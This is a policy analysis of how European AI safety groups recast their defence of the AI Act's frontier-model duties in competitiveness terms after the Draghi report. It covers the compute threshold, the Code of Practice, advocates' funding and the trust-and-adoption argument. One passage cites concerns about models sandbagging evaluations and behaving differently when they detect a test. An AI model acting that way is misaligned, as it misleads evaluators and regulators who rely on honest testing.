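# How European AI Safety Advocates Recast Frontier-Model Rules for the EU's Competitiveness Agenda

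## The model rules, the advocates and the competitiveness agenda

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, adopted it in 2024. Most of its articles deal with particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. One short chapter covers the companies that make large AI models and places extra duties on the makers of the most capable ones. The safety advocates are a small group of non-profit organisations and think tanks concerned mainly with severe harm from such models. They worked on that chapter during the law's negotiation and afterwards on how to apply it.

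In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's slow growth that counted EU digital law among the causes. The European Commission, the EU's executive, took up much of the report and began to judge digital rules by what they cost business. The safety advocates kept defending the frontier-model rules, but added arguments about trust, legal certainty, sovereignty and security to their older argument about severe harm. Changing the reasons given for a rule in this way is different from asking for a weaker rule, though outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart.

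### What the law requires of model makers

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many products. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The full definition, on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page, excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before bringing them to market. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU. If a bank builds a customer-service tool on GPT-5, the bank is a downstream firm, and OpenAI keeps the duties for the underlying model.

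Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation that the authorities can request, and give downstream firms the information they need to build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission (2025) explained in its July guidelines that the last two duties exist because training uses vast amounts of text, images and video, some of it under copyright. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties under certain conditions, but not if the model carries systemic risk.

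The extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, including to products built on the model. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples such as easier development of chemical or biological weapons, problems of control over autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation. The law therefore already covers the catastrophic cases that most worry safety advocates, alongside harms that consumer and civil-rights groups work on. It also had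 an economic side before Draghi's report, since the definition refers to the Union market and, as Marcelin notes, the Act's declared aims include a better internal market and the uptake of trustworthy AI.

Risk of this kind is hard to measure directly, so the Act starts with the amount of computation used in training. Under Article 51, a model counts as having high-impact capabilities, unless its provider shows otherwise, once its training has taken more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The Act uses training compute as a proxy for ability because models trained with more of it tend to be more powerful, according to Privacy-Web's *Hoe worden AI-modellen voor algemene doeleinden gereguleerd*.

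A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model passes the compute threshold or it learns that the model will, under Article 52 (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*). The provider can contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), that evidence must show that the model presents no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It bases that decision on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality of the training data, the degree of autonomy and the number of users. A model available to at least 10,000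 registered business users in the EU counts as having high reach.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act (a legal instrument that needs no full legislative procedure) when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and national governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

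A model on the wrong side of the line brings its provider the duties of Article 55, on top of those in Article 53:

- The provider evaluates the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
- It assesses the systemic risks that the model could cause in the EU and takes steps to reduce them.
- It keeps track of serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, together with possible corrections.
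- It protects the model and the physical infrastructure behind it against theft and attack.

These systemic-risk duties were less unusual when lawmakers adopted them than they later seemed. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, an explainer for American policymakers, noted that the testing requirements were consistent with reporting rules that the United States then had for some developers. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the American rules.

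Article 55 leaves much open, including how much cybersecurity is "adequate" and how far a company must reduce a risk. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives more detail. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models, and a Safety and Security chapter for those whose models carry systemic risk. A company that signs up to the Safety and Security chapter writes down in advance how it will identify and test for severe risks and at what point it would consider a risk unacceptable. It then sends the AI Office a report on each model before release.

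Signing the Code is voluntary, but Articles 53 and 55 impose the same duties on companies whether or not they sign. A signatory can point to the Code as evidence of compliance, while a company that doesn't sign has to convince the AI Office by other means. In practice, much of what the duties require from day to day is set out in a document that officials and experts can revise without a vote in Parliament. Anyone who wanted lighter duties could seek changes to the Code or the threshold without trying to change the law itself.

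### How the model rules differ from the high-risk rules

Complaints about "the AI Act" are mostly about its high-risk rules, not its rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules cover AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. A system is a finished tool with a purpose, while a general-purpose model is a component that could end up in thousands of tools. Whether a system is high-risk depends on how it is used, not on the computing power behind it, so a modest program that ranks job applicants can qualify. The duties apply to providers, importers, distributors and the organisations that deploy the system, so they affect many ordinary European companies, including many that would not describe themselves as AI firms.

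Enforcement differs too. Marcelin explains that national authorities enforce the high-risk rules, with bodies that assess some systems before sale and market surveillance authorities that check them afterwards. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and a single point of contact. In March 2026 the Commission's list of contact points had only eight of a possible 27 entries, so a company selling a high-risk product across the EU might not know whom to contact. Only the AI Office has the power to enforce the model rules. The Act as adopted allows the Commission to fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

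Because of this difference, an argument that the AI Act burdens small manufacturers, or that 27 authorities will each interpret it differently, can be sound for the high-risk rules but have little bearing on Article 55.

### What Draghi wrote about AI rules

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked Draghi for his report (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025), which was published on 9 September 2024 as *The future of European competitiveness* (European Commission, 2024). Draghi's main finding is that Europe has fallen behind the United States in productivity, largely because it has so few technology companies. Regulation is only one of the many causes he lists, which also include limited venture capital, scattered research funding and a single market that remains fragmented in the areas that matter to young firms.

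Draghi does name the systemic-risk rules within that item, though. On page 27 of the report's first part, he writes that the EU has around 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argues that many of these laws take a precautionary approach, dictating business practices in advance to avert risks that may come later. His example is the AI Act's additional requirements for general-purpose models above a set level of computing power, "a threshold which some state-of-the-art models already exceed". This is the 10^25 presumption. Kirkwood (2024), in *Draghi's European Competitiveness Report*, quoted the sentence a day after the report's publication and took it to mean that Draghi found the rule excessive. Safety advocates who feared that the competitiveness agenda would target their part of the law could therefore cite this passage.

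The compute threshold is an odd example for Draghi's case against digital regulation. He argues that compliance costs a lot whatever the size of the company, so only large firms, often from outside the EU, can afford it, and young European firms stay small or avoid operating in the EU. But a compute threshold spares small developers and catches companies that can pay for an enormous training run. One page later, Draghi estimates that training a next-generation system could soon cost a billion dollars, and ten billion by the end of the decade. The rule is meant to catch state-of-the-art models, so it is not a defect that some of them exceed the threshold.

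A stronger version of his complaint is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. As chips and methods improve, more companies can afford 10^25 operations, and a rule meant for the frontier can end up covering firms well behind it, including European ones. A start-up might also dislike the prospect of facing heavier rules if it crossed the threshold. Bertuzzi's report that tens of models are approaching the threshold gives the first worry some substance, but it supports updating the threshold, which Article 51 already provides for. It adds little to the case against the extra duties themselves.

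Draghi's remedies are milder than his diagnosis. He asks the EU to assess how digital and other regulation affects small companies, with the aim of excluding small and medium-sized enterprises from rules that only large companies can meet. He proposes certain exemptions for AI experiments by companies in ten strategic sectors, from cars to pharmaceuticals, if they join a common plan. He also proposes harmonised rules for national "sandboxes", where firms try out products under a regulator's supervision. None of these proposals would have removed the duties of a company like OpenAI or Google. His other complaint about AI law was that the AI Act overlaps with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The European Parliamentary Research Service highlighted this complaint a year later when it traced the origins of the Commission's digital simplification plans.

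The report also contained material that defenders of the model rules could use. Its third main area for action, after innovation and decarbonisation, is security, which Draghi calls "a precondition for sustainable growth". He warns that Europe's reliance on imported digital technology leaves it open to coercion. heise online's *Draghi competition report* put the danger of "becoming completely dependent on AI models developed abroad" near the top of its account. If Europe is going to run its economy on models from elsewhere, somebody in Europe arguably ought to be able to check them, though Draghi does not draw that conclusion. Kirkwood also gave an early reply to Draghi on the burden of regulation, citing the law professor Anu Bradford, who holds that a single EU data law helps innovation more than it hinders it, because the alternative is 27 different national laws.

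### From the report to enforcement

Von der Leyen's political guidelines and her instructions to the new commissioners took over many of the recommendations, according to the European Commission's *The Draghi report* page. The Commission then built its programme for the next five years on Draghi's analysis, in a roadmap it called the competitiveness compass. The main dates are these:

| Date | Event |
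|---|---|
| 9 September 2024 | The Commission publishes the Draghi report. |
| January 2025 | The Commission presents the competitiveness compass. |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice. |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55, begin to apply. |
| 16 September 2025 | The Commission opens a call for views on simplifying digital law. |
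| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act. |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers over model providers. |

The Code and the model duties arrived when the simplification agenda was already under way. For their first year the duties were binding, but the Commission could not fine companies for ignoring them. The advocates were defending rules with no enforcement record, and neither they nor their opponents could point to what the rules had cost in practice or what harm they had prevented.

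The call of September 2025 was explicitly linked to Draghi. *Can Brussels change* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, described the simplification package as a direct response to his finding on overregulation, and noted that the Commission held a conference on his report the same day as the call. At the conference, Draghi asked for a pause in the high-risk rules but, according to Euronews (2025), did not criticise the Code. In late October the Commission still denied that it would stop the clock on the AI Act, while preparing what Euronews (2025) called possible burden relief for companies. Three weeks later it proposed the AI Omnibus, which in its final form delayed the high-risk rules and left the 10^25 presumption unchanged.

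Marcelin describes the "simplification" in that proposal as a further centralisation, so it did not only mean less supervision. The AI Office would also oversee AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, as well as systems whose maker had built the underlying model too. Companies could welcome dealing with one authority instead of many, and safety advocates could welcome a stronger AI Office for its own sake.

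### Who the safety advocates are

The organisations are few and mostly small. The best known is the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014 whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark. On its *About us* page, the institute describes its purpose as reducing "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies". Its two priorities in Europe are the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons. It runs the website where many people look up the text of the AI Act. The institute says its head of European policy, Risto Uuk, "contributed to shaping" the law's provisions on general-purpose models and systemic risk. Organisations like to claim influence, but this claim does place the institute close to the exact rules that Draghi later singled out.

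It is also by far the richest of the group. InfluenceWatch's American profile, *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, records revenue of under half a million dollars in 2020 and almost $550 million in 2021. The institute's entry in the Bundestag lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), puts its 2025 donations at about €38.5 million. About 99.9 per cent of that came from one donor, the Lightcone Foundation, without restrictions on use. These sums cover the institute's work worldwide, so they don't show how much it spends in Brussels. It declared no spending on lobbying in Germany.

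The Future Society, a non-profit with its head office in Boston, had a total budget of €1,990,992 for 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a copy of its EU Transparency Register entry as it stood in September 2024. The largest named contributions were €750,000 from DALHAP Investments, €377,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and €365,000 from the Future of Life Institute, with smaller amounts from the Laidir Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Four people spent part of their time on EU matters, the equivalent of two full-time posts. The organisation writes policy memos on the AI Act, the Code of Practice and the AI Office, and runs an annual conference, the Athens Roundtable. The register lists seven meetings with commissioners' staff between August 2022 and June 2024. Five concerned the AI Act, and four of those were with the same official,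 Werner Stengg, so the organisation's access was real but narrow. The Future of Life Institute supplied about 18 per cent of The Future Society's budget that year, so the two are not wholly independent when they sign the same letter.

Steven Schuurman, a Dutch technology entrepreneur, and Laurens de Groot, a social entrepreneur, conceived the Centre for Future Generations in 2021, and it moved its headquarters to Brussels in 2023. It works on AI, neurotechnology, biotechnology and climate interventions. According to its *Our mission* page, its money comes from foundations, public institutions and individuals, and it refuses primary support from governments, companies or political parties. *Our Policy Plan 2026-2028* lists Schuurman as chair of the board, and the *CFG Annual Report 2025* thanks the co-founders and early donors and announces a move to a broader base of funders. The Centre's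 AI team has since left to form an independent foundation, Arq, under Max Reddel. Europe 2031's *About* page describes Arq as a Brussels think tank "focused on preparing Europe for transformative AI", wording that already moves away from the language of extreme risk.

Pour Demain is a think tank with staff in Brussels and Switzerland. Its 2026 recruitment notice, *AI Safety Policy Programme Lead*, puts shaping the implementation of the AI Act first among the tasks and also lists funding for safe AI research and a Swiss AI summit in 2027. Its EU policy lead, Jimmy Farrell, previously worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of the European Parliament's internal market committee, according to his OECD profile, *Jimmy Farrell*. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well AI companies manage risk and helps write technical standards.

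The advocates also include two national groups. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, described a team of eight when it introduced itself. It combined technical research with work on the Code of Practice and advice to the French government on a national evaluation laboratory. In Germany, the Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen (KIRA) studies the social effects of advanced AI and declares 2.25 full-time posts for lobbying in the Bundestag lobby register (2026).

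The technology industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions and has the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, up from €113 million and 699 in 2023, according to a count by two campaign groups reported in Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Ten companies and associations, including Meta and Microsoft, account for €49 million of that, according to figures Euronews published. The Future Society's entire 2023 budget, including the conference, was little more than one per cent of the industry total.

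These comparisons are rough. The data in the EU register are self-declared, except for Parliament badges and Commission meetings, and Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a training presentation for journalists, warns of implausible entries and weak sanctions. Non-commercial organisations have not had to declare a lobbying budget since September 2021, so there is no public total for the advocates' spending in Brussels. The industry figure covers every digital file from competition law to telecoms, and nobody has separated out the spending on Article 55. Still, the gap in staff is too wide for flaws in the register to explain. Groups with two or eight people could not hold as many meetings as the industry, and after 2024 many of the officials they needed to persuade had instructions to think about growth.

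## What changed in the advocates' case and what did not

People who worried about advanced AI disagreed about the Draghi report when it came out. In one early online discussion, a participant who summarised the report accepted most of its diagnosis of the European economy but worried about what it might mean for frontier AI rules worldwide. The participant also noted that the report criticises the compute threshold but does not discuss AI risks or safety in general.

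Someone replied that AI policies differ, and that safety rules were unlikely to cost the maker of a frontier model much, so cutting other red tape on AI might even be good. Another participant thought the group underrated the cost and guessed, without any calculation, that safety policy might lower European GDP by 0.2 per cent over ten years. A few comments can't represent a whole field, but some supporters of safety rules evidently accepted much of Draghi's economic argument from the start, so their reasons for talking about growth were not only tactical.

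### What counts as reframing

A group reframes a rule when it asks for the same duty as before, or a stricter one, but gives a reason it had not used before. To tell whether this has happened, a reader has to compare both the demands and the reasons in the group's earlier and later texts.

An organisation reframes its case when it asks for the same policy for a new reason. For example, suppose that in 2023 it wanted companies to test their models because a model might help someone make a biological weapon, and in 2025 it wanted the same tests because banks won't buy untested models. If it asked for fewer tests in 2025, it made a concession, whatever reasons it gave. If it gave both reasons in 2023 and put the banks first only in 2025, it changed its emphasis. If it put the banks first in both years, it was repeating an old argument, perhaps to officials who had only just begun to listen.

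A group that supports raising the threshold of 10^25 operations is asking the law to cover fewer models. However, the Act itself requires the Commission to keep the figure up to date, so whether this is a concession depends on whether the new figure would still cover the most capable models. The advocates' task also changed. In 2021 they were asking lawmakers to write duties for model makers, and by 2026 they were asking the Commission to enforce them.

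### The warning of 2021

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, regulated AI only by its use and had no separate duties for model makers. The Future of Life Institute's response, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (4 August 2021), predicted that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3", OpenAI's language model of the time (quoted in the reading note *Brakel2021FLIPosition*). The institute wanted the law to require a risk assessment of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses. A system with hundreds of possible uses would otherwise fit badly into a law that sorted AI by stated purpose.

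The dangers the Future of Life Institute described in its 2021 position paper on the AI Act were fairly ordinary. According to another reading note, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, the institute cited sentences in which GPT-3 linked Muslims with violence. It also cited political micro-targeting, which may barely harm any one voter but can affect a whole election. The paper had three main headings: the full and future risks of AI, fundamental rights, and "Boost AI innovation in Europe". Under the innovation heading, the institute asked for better sandboxes, but also for a European AI board with the power to change the Act on its own. It was therefore already using an economic heading to ask for a stronger regulator in 2021.

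Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) also responded to the consultation, in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*. They welcomed the aim of "trustworthy, safe and beneficial uses of AI" and pointed to the emergence of increasingly general-purpose systems that other developers adapt for particular fields.

Five years later, Uuk cited the warning in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) to answer critics who say ChatGPT took the negotiators by surprise. In Uuk's account, ChatGPT made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore". Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, raised the possibility of separate treatment for general-purpose AI in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. France continued the work in 2022, and the governments agreed on some duties late that year. Parliament added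 a tiered regime in June 2023, and the two sides settled on the final structure in December.

Uuk works for the institute that gave the warning, so the story reflects well on him. But the institute had already described the Slovenian article in a May 2022 paper, before ChatGPT existed. The demand for duties on the makers of general-purpose AI is therefore about three years older than Draghi's report.

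### The Future of Life Institute before and after Draghi

The Future of Life Institute turned its warning into draft legal articles in 2022. It published *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) in March, and in May *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) explained more fully why general-purpose systems needed rules. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) set out what the institute wanted from the final negotiations. The institute's *EU Commission Manifesto* (2024) followed in March 2024, six months before the Draghi report.

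The main text published after the report is Uuk's (2026) *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, which responds to the Commission's draft rules for examining models and taking action against companies that break the law.

| Text | First reason given | Risks named | Who benefits | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, August 2021 | The law should cover AI's full and future risks | Bias, harm to elections | People affected by AI, innovative firms | Assessment of all intended uses and foreseeable misuses |
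| Future of Life Institute, May 2022 | Leaving general-purpose AI out could stifle innovation | Bias, extremist content, leaks of personal data | Small firms and start-ups | Assessment involving an outside body before sale |
| Brakel and Uuk, July 2023 | AI pioneers are warning of a safety threat | Chemical, biological and cyber weapons, disinformation, alignment failures | European developers and small firms | Independent certification before release |
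| Future of Life Institute, March 2024 | AI's dangers are becoming more urgent | "Possibly catastrophic risks" | Victims of AI harm, customers, start-ups | A well-funded AI Office, strict liability for systemic models |
| Uuk, April 2026 | The draft rules provide legal certainty | Systemic risks, models that underperform on purpose in tests | Downstream firms, the public | Deep access to models, independent evaluators, recurring penalties |

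The institute's leading argument changed several times before Draghi. Its July 2023 paper put safety first and its April 2026 paper put business first, but its May 2022 paper had also opened with business. The institute took that 2022 argument from ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI. If the law left out the makers of general-purpose systems, the firms that used them would bear the whole burden of compliance. Small firms might then lose access to the best systems, which would put Europe at a disadvantage against the United States or China. The 2022 paper turned to opacity, bias and surprising behaviour after making this argument. By July 2023 leading AI researchers were warning in public about advanced AI, and Brakel and Uuk opened that month's paper with those warnings.

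Most of the competitiveness arguments were in place before September 2024:

- In March 2022 the Future of Life Institute proposed a single European sandbox, with extra services that would offset some of the Act's burden. Its stated reason was to put Europe "at the forefront of AI development".
- In October 2022 ten civil society organisations argued in an open letter that there were "only a handful of providers", all with ample resources. The letter, which Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) reproduces in part, asked for duties in proportion to control and resources. A small-business alliance also made an early call to share the burden.
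- In July 2023 Brakel and Uuk wrote that computing power, data and talent would decide Europe's future in AI, and that regulation would not. They thought that solid rules could help European developers build "a global brand for trustworthy AI". Clear duties along the supply chain would also make it easier to switch to European models once these had matured.
- In March 2024 the Future of Life Institute argued that differing national liability laws created uncertainty that "hinders European competitiveness". Common rules would show customers which providers were reliable and so encourage them to use AI.

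By 2024, the institute had already based arguments on trust, legal certainty and dependence on foreign suppliers, and the manifesto also tied Europe's "future security" to AI rules. The institute had some basis for judging where policy was going, because competitiveness was already an official aim of EU policy on AI. *The EU’s approach to artificial intelligence centres on excellence and trust*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), stated that aim shortly before the Act's publication in 2024.

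In April 2026, Uuk makes a new use of legal certainty by applying it to the Commission's power to inspect models. In 2024 the phrase referred to start-ups facing different liability laws in different countries. The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means", and the draft rules specify that this access includes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure that hosts it. Uuk supports the list because it would make evaluations more rigorous and limit "protracted legal battles" over the extent of the Commission's power. He uses the same reasoning to ask for clear rules on recurring penalties for companies that keep breaking the law. This meets the definition of reframing because the reason is new and the demand is for stronger enforcement.

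His argument about downstream firms is also partly new. In 2022 the institute worried that these small companies would have to do the model makers' compliance work. In 2026 Uuk still presents the duty as protecting them from that work, but now also from retaliation. A firm that reports its supplier to the Commission could face higher prices, worse access or the end of its service, and Uuk worries that firms won't dare to complain. He therefore asks the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential.

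### Whether the institute asked for less

The advocates dropped one large demand. In 2023 Brakel and Uuk wanted accredited outside auditors to certify general-purpose systems before release, but the seven recommendations of April 2026 include no such requirement. The requirement was already missing from the seven key recommendations of March 2024, when the institute called the Act "a done deal" and turned to implementation. The institute stopped asking for mandatory certification because the negotiations had ended without it. It did so before Draghi published his report, so the change can't count as a concession to the competitiveness agenda.

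The 2026 demands work within the law as adopted but are mostly stricter than the Commission's draft. Uuk wants the Commission to be able to impose emergency measures after proceedings have opened, to publish summaries of its evaluations, and to examine versions of a model without its safety restrictions. He is more lenient about who can serve as an evaluator. Until August 2028, evaluators could come straight from AI companies without restrictions based on their past ties, though they would have to give up current ties and could not join a model provider for a year after their appointment. He justifies this exception by the shortage of qualified experts and does not present it as relief for business.

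The older safety concerns remain, though some have moved from the opening to the technical detail. Uuk justifies access to a model's internals by citing METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had cautioned that its test of OpenAI's o3 was not robust to "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. He also wants longer evaluations, partly because models may behave differently when they detect a test. Both concerns are about models misleading their evaluators, and are close to the "alignment failures" that Brakel and Uuk named in 2023. In his July article, Uuk writes openly of large-scale cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats.

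For the institute, therefore, the change after Draghi was mostly one of emphasis, with a clear reframing in the case for inspection powers.

### Other groups

The Future Society made a market argument from the beginning. One of the three main recommendations in its response to the 2021 proposal, "Trust in Excellence & Excellence in Trust", was to avoid a "lemons market", according to the reading note *FutureSociety2021TrustInExcellence*. This is an economics term for a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, so they won't pay extra for quality and bad products drive out the good. The Future Society's remedy was to require transparency and put the regulatory burden on AI providers and developers, who have the most information. In another recommendation, on risk, it argued that a law focused on intended purposes could not deal with the speed of change or with AI's wider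 effects on society.

The Future Society's "Closing the Gap" (2025) recommended improvements in five areas to the third draft of the Code of Practice. The evidence is too limited to show whether the group's reasons changed after Draghi's report, but it does show that the group was defending AI rules as good for the market three years before the report.

The Centre for Future Generations gave a safety reason in its guide to the Act, saying that general-purpose systems "can also cause large-scale harm" as they become more capable and more widely used. Arq, the Centre's former AI team, describes its purpose in milder terms, but a new organisation's description of itself and an undated guide to a law are too different to show whether the advocates reframed their case.

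### Other explanations for the change

Even the Future of Life Institute may have opened with legal certainty for reasons other than Draghi's report. The 2021 and 2023 papers were about what a law should contain, while the 2026 feedback was about the procedure for enforcing one. Legal certainty is a natural opening for a comment on procedure, so Uuk might have written the same first page without Draghi's report.

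The advocates' case also depended on their audience. In spring 2025, more than six months after Draghi's report, *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* asked AI safety researchers to respond to a Commission consultation on the rules for general-purpose models. The post still argued for stronger safety rules on the older grounds. Its author feared that the rules would deal with copyright and vague ideas of bias but neglect "existential or alignment-relevant risk". In the replies, one EU citizen raised competitiveness as an objection, saying that strict rules might lead AI companies to withhold their best models from Europe. Another commenter, from a safety organisation, told the author that the draft Code already listed loss of control among its risks. Advocates separately disagreed about how openly to discuss such risks with officials.

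Published texts also leave out what advocates told officials in private. The EU register lists The Future Society's meetings with commissioners' staff, but not what the group argued in them. A change of wording doesn't reveal the motive behind it, either. Uuk may think legal certainty is the best reason for inspection powers, or he may have chosen it because the Commission uses the same phrase to justify its own draft.

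## The argument that safety rules build trust and adoption

Some defenders of the model rules say that they will help Europe's economy, because companies will use more AI once they can trust it. The Future Society made a version of this argument in 2021, when it warned of a "lemons market" in which buyers can't tell good AI from bad. Under the simplification agenda the argument gained a new use, since it turns a safety duty into a measure for growth. It runs like this:

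1. Europe has more to gain from using AI across its economy than from building frontier models.
2. Companies hold back from using AI partly because they distrust the models.
3. The duties on model makers make the models more trustworthy.
4. Buyers notice the difference.
5. The duties therefore raise adoption.

Safer models won't persuade companies to adopt AI if they are holding back because they have nobody who can run the software. Companies also won't be reassured by duties they never hear about.

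### Nemitz and Oueslati's version

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) published *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* on 30 June 2025, when the Code was almost finished. They accused a few American companies of using privileged access to the Commission to water down the text. Paul Nemitz had retired that year from the Commission, where he had been a director and principal adviser. Amin Oueslati works on the AI Act at The Future Society. Most of their article is about lobbying and the public interest, but near the end they say they expect model makers to respond to the Code by investing in safer and more transparent models, and to profit from this in the medium term.

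They give two reasons. The first is that the Code would create a standard of reasonable care, which would make the risks of general-purpose models insurable. The second is that a lack of safety, reliability and trust is already a recognised obstacle to AI adoption in Europe, a view they attribute to both Europe's "industrial champions" and the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They offer no figures for either.

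The insurance claim depends on the standard of care, which is the level of caution that a court expects from a reasonable company. A company that falls below it is negligent and may have to pay for the harm. A liability insurer has to estimate how often courts will hold its customers at fault, which is hard if nobody knows what reasonable care means for the maker of a frontier model. The Code lists concrete steps, such as testing for severe risks before release. An insurer could check whether a company has taken them and set its price accordingly.

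The insurer still needs to know how likely the harm is and how much it would cost, and frontier models are too new to have a long history of claims. Insurers pool losses that happen independently, as most house fires do, but a flaw in one popular model could hurt thousands of downstream firms in the same week. In the worst cases that the Act covers, such as help with a biological weapon, the losses could exceed what any insurer can pay. A standard of care therefore helps less with the extreme risks that most worry safety advocates than with moderate ones.

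This insurance may also do little for the companies that are supposed to adopt AI. If a bank's customer-service tool gives wrong advice about a mortgage, the bank will want to know who pays. But the Code's Safety and Security chapter is about severe risks, so a court would learn little from it about how much care OpenAI owed to mortgage customers.

### Arthur Mensch as a witness

Nemitz and Oueslati also cited Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French model maker Mistral AI, as saying that Europe's key problem was market fragmentation and a lack of AI adoption, not regulation. Mensch made similar remarks at an industry congress in March 2025. Euronews (2025) reported his complaint that Europe's many telecoms operators make it harder to deploy AI on a large scale, and ITdaily reported that he considered fragmentation a bigger problem than overregulation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's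 AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* that he called the AI Act premature and too focused on technology, but didn't think it was Europe's biggest problem. He also named the ambition of European companies to integrate AI as a major challenge.

This helped the advocates, because Mistral is the European company that critics of the model rules most often want to protect. But in July 2025 Mensch signed a chief executives' letter asking for a two-year pause, as ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* reported, and the pause would have covered the model duties.

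The remark and the signature are compatible, because a chief executive can think that regulation is a lesser problem and still want less of it. Mensch had told lawmakers for years to regulate how people use models rather than the models themselves, a position that TIME described in 2024. According to Szczepanski (2026), in *AI*, he told the French National Assembly in May 2026 that Europe's weaknesses included administrative roadblocks, low investment, energy and public procurement. Mistral AI has also published a playbook for Europe that calls for faster adoption and for simpler regulation "without sacrificing values".

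Mensch's view lends weight to the claim that Europe should use more AI, though his company earns money when it does. He has not claimed that imposing duties on model makers would increase AI use.

### What Europe gains from using AI

*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for Eurochambres, the federation of European chambers of commerce, found a positive and significant relationship between AI adoption and labour productivity across European countries. The relationship was strongest for image recognition and the automation of business processes. Colajanni used a fixed-effects regression, which removes differences that stay constant over time, such as one country always being richer than another. This method can't establish whether AI made companies more productive or companies that were already improving adopted AI sooner.

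In *Artificial Intelligence*, Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026) cite estimates that AI will raise economy-wide productivity by anywhere from 0.1 to 2.5 per cent a year. At the low end, the gains from faster adoption would hardly justify a political fight.

The argument depends only on adoption being worthwhile, so the lack of a comparison between using AI and building it matters less than it seems to. Policymakers would have to weigh one against the other only if the duties slowed European model makers while speeding up their customers. Draghi's estimate of the cost of a next-generation training run suggests that the duties would slow few European companies.

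### Why companies hold back

In 2025, 20 per cent of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI, according to Eurostat figures in The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, also asks about the reasons for not using it. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, published the 2025 answers from medium-sized and large companies:

| Reason for not using AI | Companies with 50–249 employees | Companies with 250 or more |
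|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10.51% | 10.32% |
| Worries about data protection and privacy | 7.95% | 9.31% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 7.51% | 8.12% |
| Missing or poor data | 6.51% | 6.94% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | 6.38% | 6.02% |
| Cost | 5.67% | 5.51% |
| Ethical considerations | 3.45% | 3.36% |
| AI is not useful to the company | 2.09% | 1.55% |

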